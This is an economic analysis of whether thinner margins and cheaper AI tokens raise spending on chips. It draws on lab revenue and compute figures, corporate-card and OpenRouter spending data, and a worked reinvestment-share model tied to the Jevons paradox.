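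- Competing model makers sell the old model at 60 and earn nothing. If one of them alone has the better model, it can charge just under 80 and sell 40 units. It gains 800.

A training run that costs 600 is therefore worthwhile for the competitive firm but not for the monopolist. The competitive firm gains the full 800 only if nobody copies the new model. If rivals match it partway through its useful life and competition removes the extra profit, the gain shrinks in proportion. The competitive firm has to stay ahead for five eighths of the model's life to gain as much as the monopolist. With a four-month lead, it gains 533 if models last six months before something better replaces them, and 267 if they last a year. In the second case, a training run that costs 400 would be worthwhile only for the monopolist. So Arrow's conclusion can hold for a lab whose models become outdated quickly anyway,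 while Schumpeter's concern is stronger if a good model could have earned money for much longer without imitators.

Philippe Aghion and four colleagues found in *Competition and Innovation* (2005) that competition can either encourage or discourage innovation. They compared the patents of listed British companies between 1973 and 1994 with profit margins in their industries, giving more weight to patents that later patents cited often. Innovation was highest at intermediate levels of competition and lower at both ends, forming an inverted U. They argued that firms with similar technology innovate to escape competition, whereas firms that are far behind are discouraged because fierce competition leaves them little profit even if they catch up.

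The top AI labs are closely matched, which suggests that more competition could still push them to train more. Companies further behind might give up, as Poolside did when it could not raise the money for its cluster. British patents from before 1995 are weak evidence of how much competition would maximize innovation in AI. More innovation also might not mean more chip purchases, because a lab under pressure could find ways to train with fewer chips.

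So far, quick imitation hasn't stopped the leading labs from spending more on computing. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic's spending on computing grows about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and is now spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year. But both labs have had generous investors throughout, so this growth is weak evidence of what they would do if they had to rely on thin margins.

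### Nvidia's investments in its customers

In September 2025, Nvidia announced a plan to buy up to $100 billion of OpenAI's shares while OpenAI built data centres with 10 gigawatts of capacity, at an estimated cost of $500 billion. At each of ten stages, Nvidia would contribute $10 billion and OpenAI $40 billion, and about $30 billion of that $50 billion would go to Nvidia for chips. Nvidia also put $250 million into CoreWeave's stock market listing, held more than 6 percent of the company and guaranteed that it would buy $6.3 billion of CoreWeave's computing capacity if nobody else did. Nick Del Deo, an analyst at MoffettNathanson, compared the guarantee to cosigning a loan.

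Jay Goldberg of Seaport Global Securities, the only analyst then advising clients to sell Nvidia's shares, told Tully that "Nvidia is buying demand here." At each stage of the deal with OpenAI, Nvidia would invest $10 billion and sell $30 billion of chips. At a gross margin of about 75 percent, those sales would leave $22.5 billion after direct costs, more than twice the investment, and Nvidia would also own OpenAI shares. But if OpenAI would have bought the same chips anyway, the investment would bring Nvidia no extra sales. OpenAI also had to find the other 80 percent of the money, so Nvidia's support would have been of little use without other investors.

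These deals are some evidence that selling chips takes customers with money as well as cheap models. But Tully describes another motive, which is to make Nvidia less dependent on a few large customers. Three customers, which analysts identify as Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet, provided 52 percent of Nvidia's sales in the second quarter of 2025, and all three were developing their own chips. Helping OpenAI and CoreWeave grow would reduce that dependence even if there were no shortage of money for chips overall.

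A chip maker that supports weaker customers takes on more risk that they can't pay. Tully doesn't think Nvidia is repeating the mistakes of Nortel and Lucent, which lent telecom companies money to buy equipment that then sat unused. But if AI companies can't earn enough to pay the rent on data centres, the owners may default, and lenders could take back the chips and sell them. Nvidia would then lose new orders and have to compete with its own used chips.

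### How long other money could last

The obvious objection is that chip sales have boomed while model makers lost money. OpenAI lost $13.5 billion on $4.3 billion of revenue in the first half of 2025, yet it still signed some of the largest computing contracts ever. Nishball, Patel and Cheang observed in *AI Value Capture* (May 2026) that money raised by labs and neoclouds was going directly into GPU purchases. Those purchases depended on investors' expectations, which could survive a period of thin margins if investors thought it was temporary.

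Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half. A collapse in the independent labs' funding would therefore not directly affect most chip demand, although Epoch AI expected the top labs' share to grow.

Anthropic still has $131 billion, nearly as much as it has raised, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If its revenue stopped completely, this would pay for computing for more than three years at the third-quarter rate, or for about 15 months if spending kept growing fourfold a year. OpenAI needs new money sooner. It has raised an initial $11 billion in its current funding round, about as much as one quarter's adjusted loss, and has put off its stock market listing until 2027.

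The lenders behind Anthropic's TPUs expect to have paid out about $24 billion by the summer of 2027. Broadcom and two of the investment firms want to repeat the arrangement for more than 20 gigawatts of computing capacity through 2028, including for OpenAI. Epoch AI concludes that a lack of financing is unlikely to limit the growth of computing in the near term. That seems right for the next year or two, but it depends on labs' revenue continuing to grow and the first borrowers paying on time, and a long price war would put both at risk.

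Large technology companies can go the longest without profits from AI models, because advertising, shopping and software fund much of their spending. Google and Meta could train models for many years without a profit on tokens. But most large technology companies already spend more on capital investment than their operations bring in, so they can't keep increasing their spending at the current pace without borrowing. The cash from their operations also depends partly on model makers' margins, because some of it comes from AI labs that rent their computers.

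Government spending on AI depends least on model makers' margins, since governments may want domestic models for security or language reasons even if nobody profits from them. Swiss public universities, for example, trained Apertus, an open model released in 2025, on a national supercomputer. But governments spend little compared with private companies. The European Union's planned fund for very large AI computing centres, announced in February 2025, totals €20 billion, less than Anthropic now spends on computing in a year.

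Nvidia could in principle cover losses the size of OpenAI's by itself, since its net income in the October quarter was about six times OpenAI's adjusted loss in the third quarter. But it could do so only while its profits lasted, and those profits come partly from chips that OpenAI and similar companies buy with other investors' money.

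## The case that cheaper tokens raise usage but not spending

Companies usually approve AI budgets in dollars, not tokens. *Jevons Paradox in AI* (Dubach, 2026) gives the example of a bank whose head of operations has $2 million to spend on AI contract review. If the vendor cuts its token prices tenfold, the bank can review ten times as many contracts on the same budget. To get more money, the head of operations would have to tell the finance chief that the product deserves a bigger budget because it has become cheaper. Dubach expects the bank to keep spending $2 million, so the vendor sells ten times as many tokens for the same revenue.

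The bank's price elasticity in this example is exactly 1. It could easily be lower, because a bank has only so many contracts. If it had only three times as many to review, rather than ten times, it would need only $600,000. Over several years, the elasticity could also be higher, if the bank found that AI review saved enough on lawyers to justify a larger budget. The argument therefore works best within a single budget year, while data-centre owners need several years to recover the cost of their chips. Dubach thinks AI revenue can catch up with capital spending only if vendors win money that customers now spend on employees. Vendors could do that by charging for finished work instead of tokens, and Roytburg reports that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, would like to do this with enterprise customers.

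Thinner margins alone couldn't produce a tenfold price cut. A vendor with a gross margin of 60 percent could lower its price by at most 60 percent before losing money on each token, so the rest of the cut would have to come from using less chip time per token. Chip time would account for $800,000 of the bank's $2 million before the cut and at most the full $2 million afterwards. With a fixed budget, spending on chips could therefore rise if margins fell, but only up to the size of the budget, and it wouldn't rise at all if margins stayed the same.

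Ara Kharazian, lead economist at the corporate-card company Ramp, made a related argument from customers' payments. In August 2026, Kharazian wrote in *Cracks in the AI Thesis* that businesses were "hitting their limit on AI spend." A month later, *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* raised the concern that growth in volume might not make up for falling prices. In late November, the investor and writer Kedrosky (2026) went further in *Chart of the Day*, arguing that spending on tokens had stopped growing and that buyers were responding less and less to lower prices.

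### Growth in tokens and in spending

According to Dubach, Google processed 9.7 trillion tokens a month in May 2024 and 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026, 330 times as many. Use grew about 49-fold in the first year and 6.7-fold in the second. These totals cover all of Google's products, many of which are free, so they don't measure how much people would pay. Outside developers and businesses, who do pay for Google's models, increased their use more slowly, from 7 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2025 to nearly 32 billion a year later, or 4.6-fold.

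EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) uses figures from OpenRouter, a marketplace for models. Between the week of January 5, 2026 and the week of November 16, paid token use rose 44-fold, spending rose 7.6-fold and the average price fell 83 percent. In the latest four weeks, token use was 39 percent higher than in the four weeks before, but spending was the same. The figures leave out free models, subscriptions, tokens bought directly from model makers, and customers who use OpenRouter with their own model-maker accounts.

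In Ramp's data on American businesses that use its cards and software, the effective price of tokens fell 41 percent, from $1.15 per million in March 2026 to 68 cents in early September. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian 2026), published on November 11, reports a further fall of 21 percent in about a month. In October, spending rose 2.1 percent on OpenAI's tokens and 0.5 percent on Anthropic's. If these figures cover the same weeks and customers, token use rose by roughly 28 percent in a month while spending barely changed, much as in Dubach's example.

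Over a longer period, spending has risen along with token use. *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?* (Tunguz, 2026) finds that token use on Ramp rose 85-fold between January 2025 and mid-November 2026, and spending 29-fold. *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports a finding by the consulting firm Bain that token costs halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while use grew by 450 percent, which together would raise spending 2.75-fold. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* cites a smaller example from Vercel, which helps developers build websites and gives them access to AI models. In July 2026, token volume there rose 59 percent and spending rose 37 percent.

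| Data | Period | Tokens | Spending | Spending per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, all products | May 2024 to May 2026 | 330× | not available | not available |
| Google, outside developers and businesses | Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 4.6× | not available | not available |
| Bain | December 2024 to December 2025 | 5.5× | 2.75× | −50% |
| Ramp | January 2025 to November 2026 | 85× | 29× | −66% |
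| OpenRouter, paid use | January 5 to November 16, 2026 | 44× | 7.6× | −83% |
| OpenRouter, paid use | Latest four weeks | 1.39× | 1× | −28% |
| Vercel | July 2026 | 1.59× | 1.37× | −14% |

Token use grew faster than spending wherever both figures exist, but spending also grew a great deal in every data series longer than a month. The claim that cheaper tokens don't raise spending therefore depends on a few weeks of flat spending in the autumn of 2026, which could be the start of a new pattern or a pause while customers adjust to new prices. Ramp's *Spring 2026 business spending report* (2026) listed the prediction that AI spending would level off as a failed one, because average monthly spending on tokens had grown 13-fold since January 2025.

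Spending is also concentrated. In October, the top 1 percent of firms on Ramp spent a median of $10,200 per employee on AI, firms in the top 10 percent spent $801, and the median firm spent $16.32. Ramp's data covers more than 85,000 businesses, according to SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026), so the top 1 percent is some 850 firms. They account for about 80 percent of what businesses on Ramp spend on OpenAI and Anthropic. Many are venture-backed technology and finance companies, whose budgets may depend more on investor sentiment than on token prices.

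Ramp's estimates for this group change a lot as late transactions come in. Ramp first put July spending at $7,400 per employee, then at $7,976, and SaaStr later gave $9,873. Kharazian's September argument relied partly on a 9.7 percent fall in August. Holidays may explain part of that fall, as Kharazian acknowledged at the time. By October, the group was spending more than in July, and total AI spending on Ramp had reached a new peak, 1.65 percent higher than in September.

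### Two prices that move in opposite directions

The price of a fixed level of capability is falling quickly. Dubach cites researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who found that the price of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard set of test problems, falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Epoch AI found that the cost of completing a task at a given performance level falls by a factor of about 13 each year. But the MIT researchers also found that running the best available models on benchmarks costs 3 to 18 times as much each year, because each generation is larger and reasons for longer.

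Total spending depends on whether customers stay at the same quality or upgrade to the newest best model. Suppose a company pays $1 per task for the best model. At the slow end of the MIT estimates, a year later the same quality costs 20 cents per task and the new best model costs $3. The company's bill falls by 80 percent if it keeps the old quality for every task, and triples if it upgrades every task. Its spending stays the same if it upgrades about 29 percent of its tasks.

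Customers can also choose a model's effort setting, which affects how many tokens it uses. Dubach reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used 218 million output tokens on one suite of benchmarks at its highest setting, at a cost of about $10 per task, and about a tenth as many tokens at low effort. List prices for the best models have risen too. Tunguz, in *There's not enough AI*, notes that the output price of Google's flagship Gemini model rose from $1.50 to $12 per million tokens over four generations.

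So far, customers seem to have used much of the improvement to get better output rather than to cut their bills. At the slowest rate in the MIT estimates, the price of a fixed level of capability would have fallen about 19-fold between January 2025 and November 2026. Over the same period, the price businesses on Ramp paid per token fell about threefold. The comparison is rough, because MIT measured the cost of benchmark scores and Ramp measures the cost of tokens, but the difference is large. Dubach also thinks spending has followed the best models, and notes that open-weight models handle 19 percent of enterprise tokens but receive only 4 percent of the money.

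This kind of spending growth has little to do with thin margins. A customer who moves to a larger model that reasons for longer uses more chip time per task and pays for that time, even if the model maker's margin stays the same or rises.

Kharazian doubts that customers will keep moving to more expensive models. A month after Anthropic released Fable 5, the best and most expensive model on the market, it made up 6 percent of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4 percent of what they spent on its models. Fable 5 cost roughly $10 per million tokens, twice as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Kharazian concluded that it had revealed a new upper limit on what businesses would pay. One month is a short time to establish such a limit, and Kharazian later told Roytburg that businesses are willing to pay high prices but compare them with what else is available. If so, the limit depends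 on how good the cheaper models are, and would rise if a new model were much better.

*Are Frontier Models Overshooting?* (Selland, 2026) tests a similar idea from the business scholar Clayton Christensen, who argued that market leaders eventually offer more performance than most customers can use, after which sellers compete on price or convenience. About 80 percent of the tokens on OpenRouter went to models that cost less than $1 per million input tokens, and 3.3 percent went to models that cost $5 or more. But token shares understate the importance of expensive models. On Ramp, the top models from OpenAI and Anthropic took 69.5 percent of spending in October, up from 67.7 percent the month before, even though many companies had told employees to use cheaper models by default.

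### Customers who did spend more

Anthropic's sales are hard to reconcile with fixed budgets. Its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, 13.6 times the figure a year earlier, according to Tunguz. Some of this came from new customers, but the company also reported net revenue retention of 900 percent, meaning existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year before. The rate would have been 100 percent if their spending had stayed flat.

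Growth has since slowed. SaaStr calculates from Anthropic's filings that revenue was $4.72 billion in the first quarter, $11.56 billion in the second and $16.96 billion in the third. The company added $6.84 billion in the second quarter and $5.40 billion in the third. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) also reports the slowdown. Revenue still grew 47 percent in the third quarter, so spending was far from flat.

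SaaStr attributes more of the slowdown to price cuts than to summer holidays. Claude Opus 5.5 lowered the cost per task by about 40 percent compared with Opus 5, and by one reading of the filing, price cuts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. That is less than half of the extra $1.44 billion Anthropic would have needed to match its second-quarter increase. Adding the $600 million back would raise quarterly growth only from 47 to 52 percent, so something other than price must explain most of the slowdown. The estimate may also overstate the net revenue lost if it ignores the extra use the price cuts brought in.

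Anthropic's quarterly sales growth rose from 48 to 132 percent after Opus 4.5 lowered the cost per task in November 2025. Tunguz takes this to mean that the company's customers respond strongly to price, with an elasticity well above 1. But Opus 4.5 was also a better model, and customers may have bought more because it could do work that earlier models couldn't. Anthropic may also have taken business from competitors, in which case its sales could rise without the whole market spending more.

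Rogelberg reports that in June 2026 Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, cited an index from the data company Silicon Data showing that market-wide spending on language models had doubled since late 2025. Slok called this "Jevons paradox in action," because the price of a token had fallen by more than 90 percent since 2023. However, the two figures cover different periods, so it is hard to tell from them how much of the doubling came from lower prices. Roytburg reports that in the same month Citadel Securities, a trading firm, noted that an expenditure index from Silicon Data had started to fall. Citadel pointed to a split between the few companies that can afford the best models and the rest of the economy, which uses cheaper ones.

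Uber's experience fits both sides of the argument. It used up its 2026 AI budget in four months as employees made more use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The company then limited spending to $1,500 per employee per month. The new limit could have the effect that Dubach describes, because an employee who has reached it can use more tokens when the price falls without spending more. Across many companies, spending could rise in steps as managers raise the limits, and stay flat in between.

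Some of the money spent on AI seems to come from outside ordinary software budgets. The top 1 percent of firms on Ramp spend $10,200 per employee per month, or about $122,000 a year, which is as much as many salaries. The median firm on Ramp spends less than $200 per employee a year. Rogelberg quotes Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at Nvidia, saying that computing costs his team far more than its employees do, though his team is not typical because Nvidia makes the chips. Bain expects tokens eventually to account for 30 percent of companies' operating expenses and staff for 70 percent. If that happened, the limit on AI spending would depend much more on wages than on what companies used to pay for software.

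There are early signs of new uses outside programming. Customer service and support teams accounted for 13.3 percent of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October, up from 0.8 percent in June. Engineering teams still accounted for 72 percent, but their spending had fallen since the summer. Kharazian expects customer service to rely mostly on cheaper and faster models, so replacing the spending of one large engineering team would take a very large number of support conversations.

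### Agents and calls per task

Dubach mentions a theory paper that gives a reason demand could grow faster than prices fall. A lower price changes how people do each task as well as how many tasks they do. A developer may call a model only once per task when tokens are expensive. If tokens become nearly free, the developer can build an agent that calls the model hundreds of times, checks its own work and tries again.

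Suppose one call costs 10 cents, and a company would pay up to $5 to have a task done well. An agent that makes 100 calls costs $10, so the company settles for a single call. If the price falls to 1 cent, the agent costs $1 and the company starts using it. Token use rises 100-fold after a tenfold price cut, an elasticity of 2, and spending on the task rises from 10 cents to $1. The effect is largest when a price cut makes agents worthwhile for many tasks at once, and it fades once agents are used for most of those tasks.

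*No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens and Kharazian, 2026) looks for agents that work without supervision. If they worked evenly through the week, Sunday would account for about 14 percent of tokens. On Ramp, Sunday's share of tokens fell from 9.8 percent in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, close to Sunday's 6.5 percent share of ordinary card transactions. Most AI use therefore still seems to start with an employee at work.

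This is good evidence against the idea, which SaaStr repeats, that a few hundred companies with agents running day and night produce most of the labs' revenue. It is weaker evidence against the theory paper, whose argument depends on more calls per task, whether or not anyone is watching the agent. An employee who starts an agent can still set off hundreds of calls in a morning, and Bain's analysts found that tokens per query had risen as agents took on more complex work.

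### Why these growth ratios are not elasticities

Tunguz calculates that token use rises 4.3 percent on Ramp and 6.8 percent on OpenRouter when the price falls 1 percent. OpenRouter's own measure of price elasticity was 5.5 in the second quarter of 2026, 1.6 in the third and 1.2 in the fourth through November 16. If 5.5 were a true elasticity, halving the price would raise token use 45-fold and spending 23-fold.

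Tunguz's arithmetic understates the fall in price. The Ramp estimate combines an 11.1-fold rise in tokens with a 43 percent fall in price, but spending rose only 4.7-fold, so average spending per token fell by 58 percent. Using that larger fall lowers the Ramp estimate from 4.3 to 2.8. On OpenRouter, where Tunguz reports that tokens rose 50-fold and spending 21-fold, the same correction lowers the estimate from 6.8 to about 4.5.

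The corrected numbers still aren't elasticities, because price wasn't the only thing that changed. Over these periods models improved, new customers arrived and existing ones found new uses. Suppose these other changes would have multiplied token use by *g* at unchanged prices, while the price fell to a fraction *k* of its old level. If the true elasticity is *e*, token use grows by a factor of *g* times *k* to the power −*e*. Dividing the logarithm of this growth by the logarithm of 1/*k* gives

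*e* + ln *g* / ln(1/*k*).

The second term is growth that had nothing to do with price. The same data from Ramp fit very different elasticities, depending on how much of the 11.1-fold growth would have happened anyway:

| True elasticity | Growth in tokens due to lower prices | Growth in tokens due to everything else |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5× | 7.2× |
| 1 | 2.4× | 4.7× |
| 1.5 | 3.6× | 3.1× |
| 2 | 5.6× | 2× |
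| 2.8 | 11.1× | none |

Tunguz's figure is right only if better models and new customers added nothing to token use, which is hard to believe given that AI learned to do much more programming work in that period. If the elasticity were 1, better models and new customers alone would have raised token use 4.7-fold, which is also how much spending rose. Fixed budgets for existing uses, combined with rapid growth in new uses, would produce the same totals as a market in which everyone responds strongly to price.

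The ratio is also very sensitive to how far prices fall. Suppose the true elasticity is always 1 and other causes raise token use by 50 percent every quarter:

| Fall in price | Growth in tokens | Growth in spending | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.67× | 1.5× | 4.8 |
| 50% | 3× | 1.5× | 1.6 |
| 60% | 3.75× | 1.5× | 1.4 |

The buyers don't change between these quarters, but the ratio falls by more than two thirds. OpenRouter's measure could have dropped from 5.5 to 1.2 for much the same reason. EconoTimes reports that usage and spending tracked each other more closely earlier in the year, so the average price must have been falling more slowly then. The measure's decline is therefore poor evidence that customers have become less interested in cheaper tokens.

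The elasticity in OpenRouter's data was 1.2 in the latest quarter and 1 over the last four weeks, when tokens rose 39 percent and spending stayed the same. Kedrosky describes it as falling "ever closer to zero," but only spending growth has fallen to zero. If customers had ignored price completely and nothing else had changed, the 28 percent fall in the average price over those four weeks would have reduced spending by 28 percent.

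Even so, Kedrosky could be partly right about buyers. If better models and new customers would have raised token use by 20 percent over those four weeks even at unchanged prices, the true elasticity would be only about 0.45. Price cuts by themselves would then reduce spending, and total spending would stay level only because other causes kept adding to demand.

Changes in which models people use can also distort the ratio. Suppose a company buys 100 million tokens at $5 per million, then adds another 100 million for simple work on a model that has always cost 50 cents per million. Its token use doubles and its spending rises from $500 to $550, so the average price falls by 45 percent. The ratio is about 1.2, even though no seller has changed a price. If the company instead moved half of its original work to the cheaper model, the average price would fall just as much, but token use wouldn't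 change and the ratio would be zero. OpenRouter's customers send most of their tokens to cheap models, so a ratio near 1 may partly reflect growth in simple work.

Ramp's averages have the same problem, and Tunguz lists two others. Tokens that a provider has already processed and stored can cost up to 90 percent less than new ones, so an agent that rereads a long document adds many tokens but little spending. Corporate card data exclude contracts that companies sign directly with model makers and purchases through cloud marketplaces, where Anthropic earns nearly half of its revenue. Large customers could be spending more through those channels while their spending on Ramp stays flat.

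GPU rents at neoclouds rose 48 percent over the past year, according to Tunguz, and CoreWeave raised its prices by 30 to 50 percent when customers renewed their leases. These increases are hard to explain if demand for chips is stalling, though training or slow deliveries of new chips could be causing them as much as the use of cheaper tokens. Dubach's better evidence comes from Demirer and colleagues, who tried to separate the effect of price from other causes and found short-run elasticities just above 1.

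## When a fall in model margins raises spending on chips

Model makers can spend their gross profit on chips for training, so demand for chips depends on more than customers' spending on tokens. Whether chip makers gain when margins fall depends on how much of the lost gross profit would have gone into training.

The reinvestment share, *s*, is the amount a model maker spends on compute for training and research per dollar of gross profit from selling tokens. The money can come from profits or investors. If a lab earns $10 of gross profit and spends $5 on this compute, *s* is 0.5. If investors give it enough to spend $15, *s* is 1.5.

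The calculation below uses *s* to work out when thinner margins raise spending on compute. It is deliberately simple and doesn't come from a published study.

### The condition

Let *p* be the price of a token, *c* the cost of the compute needed to produce it, and *Q* the number of tokens sold. The model maker spends *cQ* on inference and earns a gross profit of (*p* − *c*)*Q*. Its total compute spending, *K*, is therefore

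*K* = *Q*[*c* + *s*(*p* − *c*)].

Suppose competition lowers the price by 1 percent, while *c* and *s* stay the same and the price elasticity is *e*.

1. The model maker loses 1 percent of *p* on every token it was already selling. Gross profit falls by *pQ*/100, so spending on training falls by *spQ*/100.
2. Customers buy *e* percent more tokens, or *eQ*/100. Each extra token brings in *c* of spending on inference and *s*(*p* − *c*) of spending on training.
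3. Total compute spending rises if the gain in step 2 is larger than the loss in step 1, which means

*e* > *sp* / [*c* + *s*(*p* − *c*)].

Calculus gives the same answer. The derivative of *K* with respect to *p* is *Q*{*s* − *e*[*c* + *s*(*p* − *c*)]/*p*}, which is negative exactly when the condition holds.

If *p* = 4 and *c* = 1, the gross margin is 75 percent, close to the median of 73 percent that *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses for model makers. The elasticity then has to exceed 0 if *s* = 0, 0.8 if *s* = 0.5, 1 if *s* = 1 and about 1.09 if *s* = 1.5. The threshold stays below 1.33 however large *s* gets, because at an elasticity of 1.33 a small price cut no longer reduces gross profit.

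Thin margins are most likely to raise chip sales when *s* = 0, because training spending then doesn't depend on gross profit and any increase in use adds to demand for chips. The argument that chip makers need profitable customers is strongest when *s* is above 1, since each dollar of lost gross profit then cuts training spending by more than a dollar.

The view that cheaper tokens don't raise spending is mainly about elasticity, but it holds only if *s* is close to 1. When *s* = 1, every dollar that customers pay ends up in compute, so compute spending can't rise unless customers spend more. If *s* = 0, cutting the price from 4 to 1.25 would let customers with a fixed budget of 400 buy 320 tokens instead of 100, and compute spending would more than triple.

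### A large price cut

If competition pushes the price from 4 down to 1.25, the gross margin falls from 75 to 20 percent. At an elasticity of 1.1, use rises from 100 tokens to about 359. Spending on inference rises from 100 to 359, and gross profit falls from 300 to 90. Total compute spending rises from 400 to 449 if *s* = 1, but falls from 550 to 494 if *s* = 1.5.

At an elasticity of 0.8, use rises only to about 254 and gross profit falls to 63. Compute spending drops from 400 to 317 if *s* = 1, and from 550 to 349 if *s* = 1.5.

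| Reinvestment share | Elasticity needed, small cut | Elasticity needed, cut to 1.25 | Compute spending before | After, elasticity 0.8 | After, elasticity 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 254 | 359 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.69 | 250 | 285 | 404 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 400 | 317 | 449 |
| 1.5 | 1.09 | 1.19 | 550 | 349 | 494 |

The size of the cut matters because the threshold moves towards *s* as the price approaches cost. Each further cut is more likely than the last to help chip makers if *s* is below 1, and less likely if *s* is above 1. With *s* = 1.5 and an elasticity of 1.1, compute spending barely changes until the price falls to about 3.67, and further cuts reduce it. In that case, a little more competition among its customers could help a chip maker, but a price war could hurt it.

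### How large the reinvestment share is

Comparing total compute spending with revenue tests whether *s* is above 1 without a split between training and inference. In the formula, total compute spending exceeds revenue only when *s* exceeds 1. Anthropic's compute bill was about two and a half times its revenue in early 2025 and less than half its revenue by the second quarter of 2026. The test requires figures that include training costs, and Lorica (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO* that these do. Anthropic's *s* therefore fell below 1 at some point in between.

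*s* can be estimated more exactly for some periods. Epoch AI, using press reports, estimates that Anthropic had revenue of $4.5 billion in 2025 and spent $2.7 billion on compute for inference and $4.1 billion on compute for research and training. Gross profit was therefore $1.8 billion, and *s* was about 2.3. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and spent $2.4 billion on inference and about $6.5 billion on research and training, so *s* was about 0.47.

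With these figures in the formula, the elasticity needed for a small price cut to raise Anthropic's compute spending fell from about 1.5 in 2025 to 0.86 in the first half of 2026. So the argument that chip makers need profitable model makers was much stronger for Anthropic in 2025 than it is now, even though that year the company had hardly any profit to reinvest. This was because each dollar of gross profit in 2025 came with more than a dollar of investors' money.

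OpenAI's *s* is harder to estimate because many of its users don't pay. Using Epoch AI's data, Zhang and colleagues estimate that in 2025 it spent $8.3 billion on compute for research and training and $8 billion on compute for inference, including $4.5 billion to serve paying users. The Energy Mag's *OpenAI's Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026), which draws on the Financial Times, gives revenue of about $13 billion. That makes *s* about 1.7 if all inference counts as a cost of sales, and about 1 if only paying users' inference does. For 2026, Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to roughly $50 billion of compute. Its annualized third-quarter revenue is $40 billion, so its *s* is probably still above 1.

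All of these numbers are averages. For a small price cut, the condition needs an *s* that measures the change in training spending per dollar change in gross profit, which could be very different even if the average is 0.47. Anthropic can't cancel most of its computing contracts, so a dollar less profit might not reduce its compute spending at all this year. But if a price war frightened investors, one dollar of lost profit could cost a lab several dollars of funding.

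Training may also respond to margins in jumps, so chip makers could see spending rise as margins fall until training suddenly stops. In *The Reverse Big Push* (2026), a paper on automation, a supplier trains a model only if it expects the margin per unit of use, multiplied by lifetime use, to cover the cost of training. Suppose training costs 250, *c* is 1 and the elasticity is 1.1. At a price of 4, lifetime gross profit is 300, so the supplier trains, and total compute spending is 350. At 2.5, gross profit is still just over 250, and compute spending reaches 418 because use has grown. At 2, gross profit is 214, which doesn't cover training. If the supplier keeps selling an older model to the same customers, compute spending drops to 214.

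AI models have little time to cover their costs. Zhang and colleagues studied weekly sales on OpenRouter and found that a typical frontier model loses half its share of revenue within 12 weeks of its launch period. They calculate that, to cover its costs at a gross margin of 60 percent, a model has to reach annual revenue of 2.6 to 3.1 times its development cost within about a month of launch. The required revenue is inversely proportional to the margin, so at 20 percent it would be about 8 to 9 times the development cost. This is a good reason to expect *s* to respond to margins eventually, although labs also use what they learn from one model in the next and don't need every model to pay for itself.

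### Price cuts that come from efficiency

The analysis so far assumes that each token needs a fixed amount of chip time. If the price falls because tokens need less chip time, the effect on chip makers is quite different.

Suppose the price per token and the chip time per token both halve. At an elasticity of 1.1, token use rises by a factor of 2.14, but each token needs half as much chip time, so chip use for inference rises by 7 percent. At an elasticity of 0.8, chip use falls by 13 percent. If the same halving of the price had come entirely out of the margin, chip use would have risen by 114 percent at the higher elasticity and 74 percent at the lower.

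Gross profit per token also halves in the efficiency case, so spending on training changes in the same proportion as spending on inference. The threshold is exactly 1 for any value of *s*.

The Jevons paradox describes this case. In *The Coal Question* (1865), William Stanley Jevons argued that, contrary to what many people assumed, more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's coal use, because they would make coal power cheaper and people would find more uses for it. The paradox occurs when a fall in the amount of a resource needed per unit of output raises total use of the resource. If the price of the output falls in the same proportion, this requires a price elasticity of demand above 1. When use of the resource falls, but by less than the efficiency gain alone would imply, economists call this a rebound effect. The 13 percent fall above is an example, since chip use would have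 halved without extra demand.

People now remember the book mainly for this idea, though its larger subject was the exhaustion of coal (Missemer, 2012). Jevons wrote that the outcome held "as a rule" and did not think it was certain in every case. John Maynard Keynes later called Jevons's argument about coal consumption "over-strained and exaggerated" (*William Stanley Jevons and The Coal Question*, 2014).

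Demirer and colleagues derive the same condition for AI. They assume that competition has already driven the price down to cost, *c*, so total spending on tokens is *c* times the quantity that customers buy at that price. A fall in *c* then raises spending only if the elasticity exceeds 1. Because this assumption leaves no margin to cut, the result can't show what a thinner margin would do. In their introduction, they describe the paradox more loosely, as falling prices increasing the total quantity demanded, which would be true of almost any product.

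Evidence for or against a Jevons paradox therefore doesn't show whether a margin cut raises compute spending, and assuming it does can lead to errors in either direction. An elasticity of 0.8 is too low for the paradox, but at *s* = 0.5 the large margin cut above still raises compute spending from 250 to 285. If the elasticity is 1.1, the paradox occurs, but the same cut lowers compute spending from 550 to 494 at *s* = 1.5. The test for the paradox and the test for margins agree only when *s* is close to 1.

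People often apply the term "Jevons paradox" without checking where the price change comes from. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) uses it for total spending that keeps climbing while chips and software get more efficient. Efficiency gains are the right kind of price cut for the term, though better models and new customers also raise spending. *Position* (2026), which proposes taxes on tokens, considers the objection that a tax would blunt the Jevons paradox by making AI more expensive. But a tax doesn't change the chip time per token, so it works like a wider margin that goes to the government. At an elasticity of 0.8, a tax that raised prices by 10 percent would reduce chip use for inference by about 7 percent, with or without a Jevons paradox.

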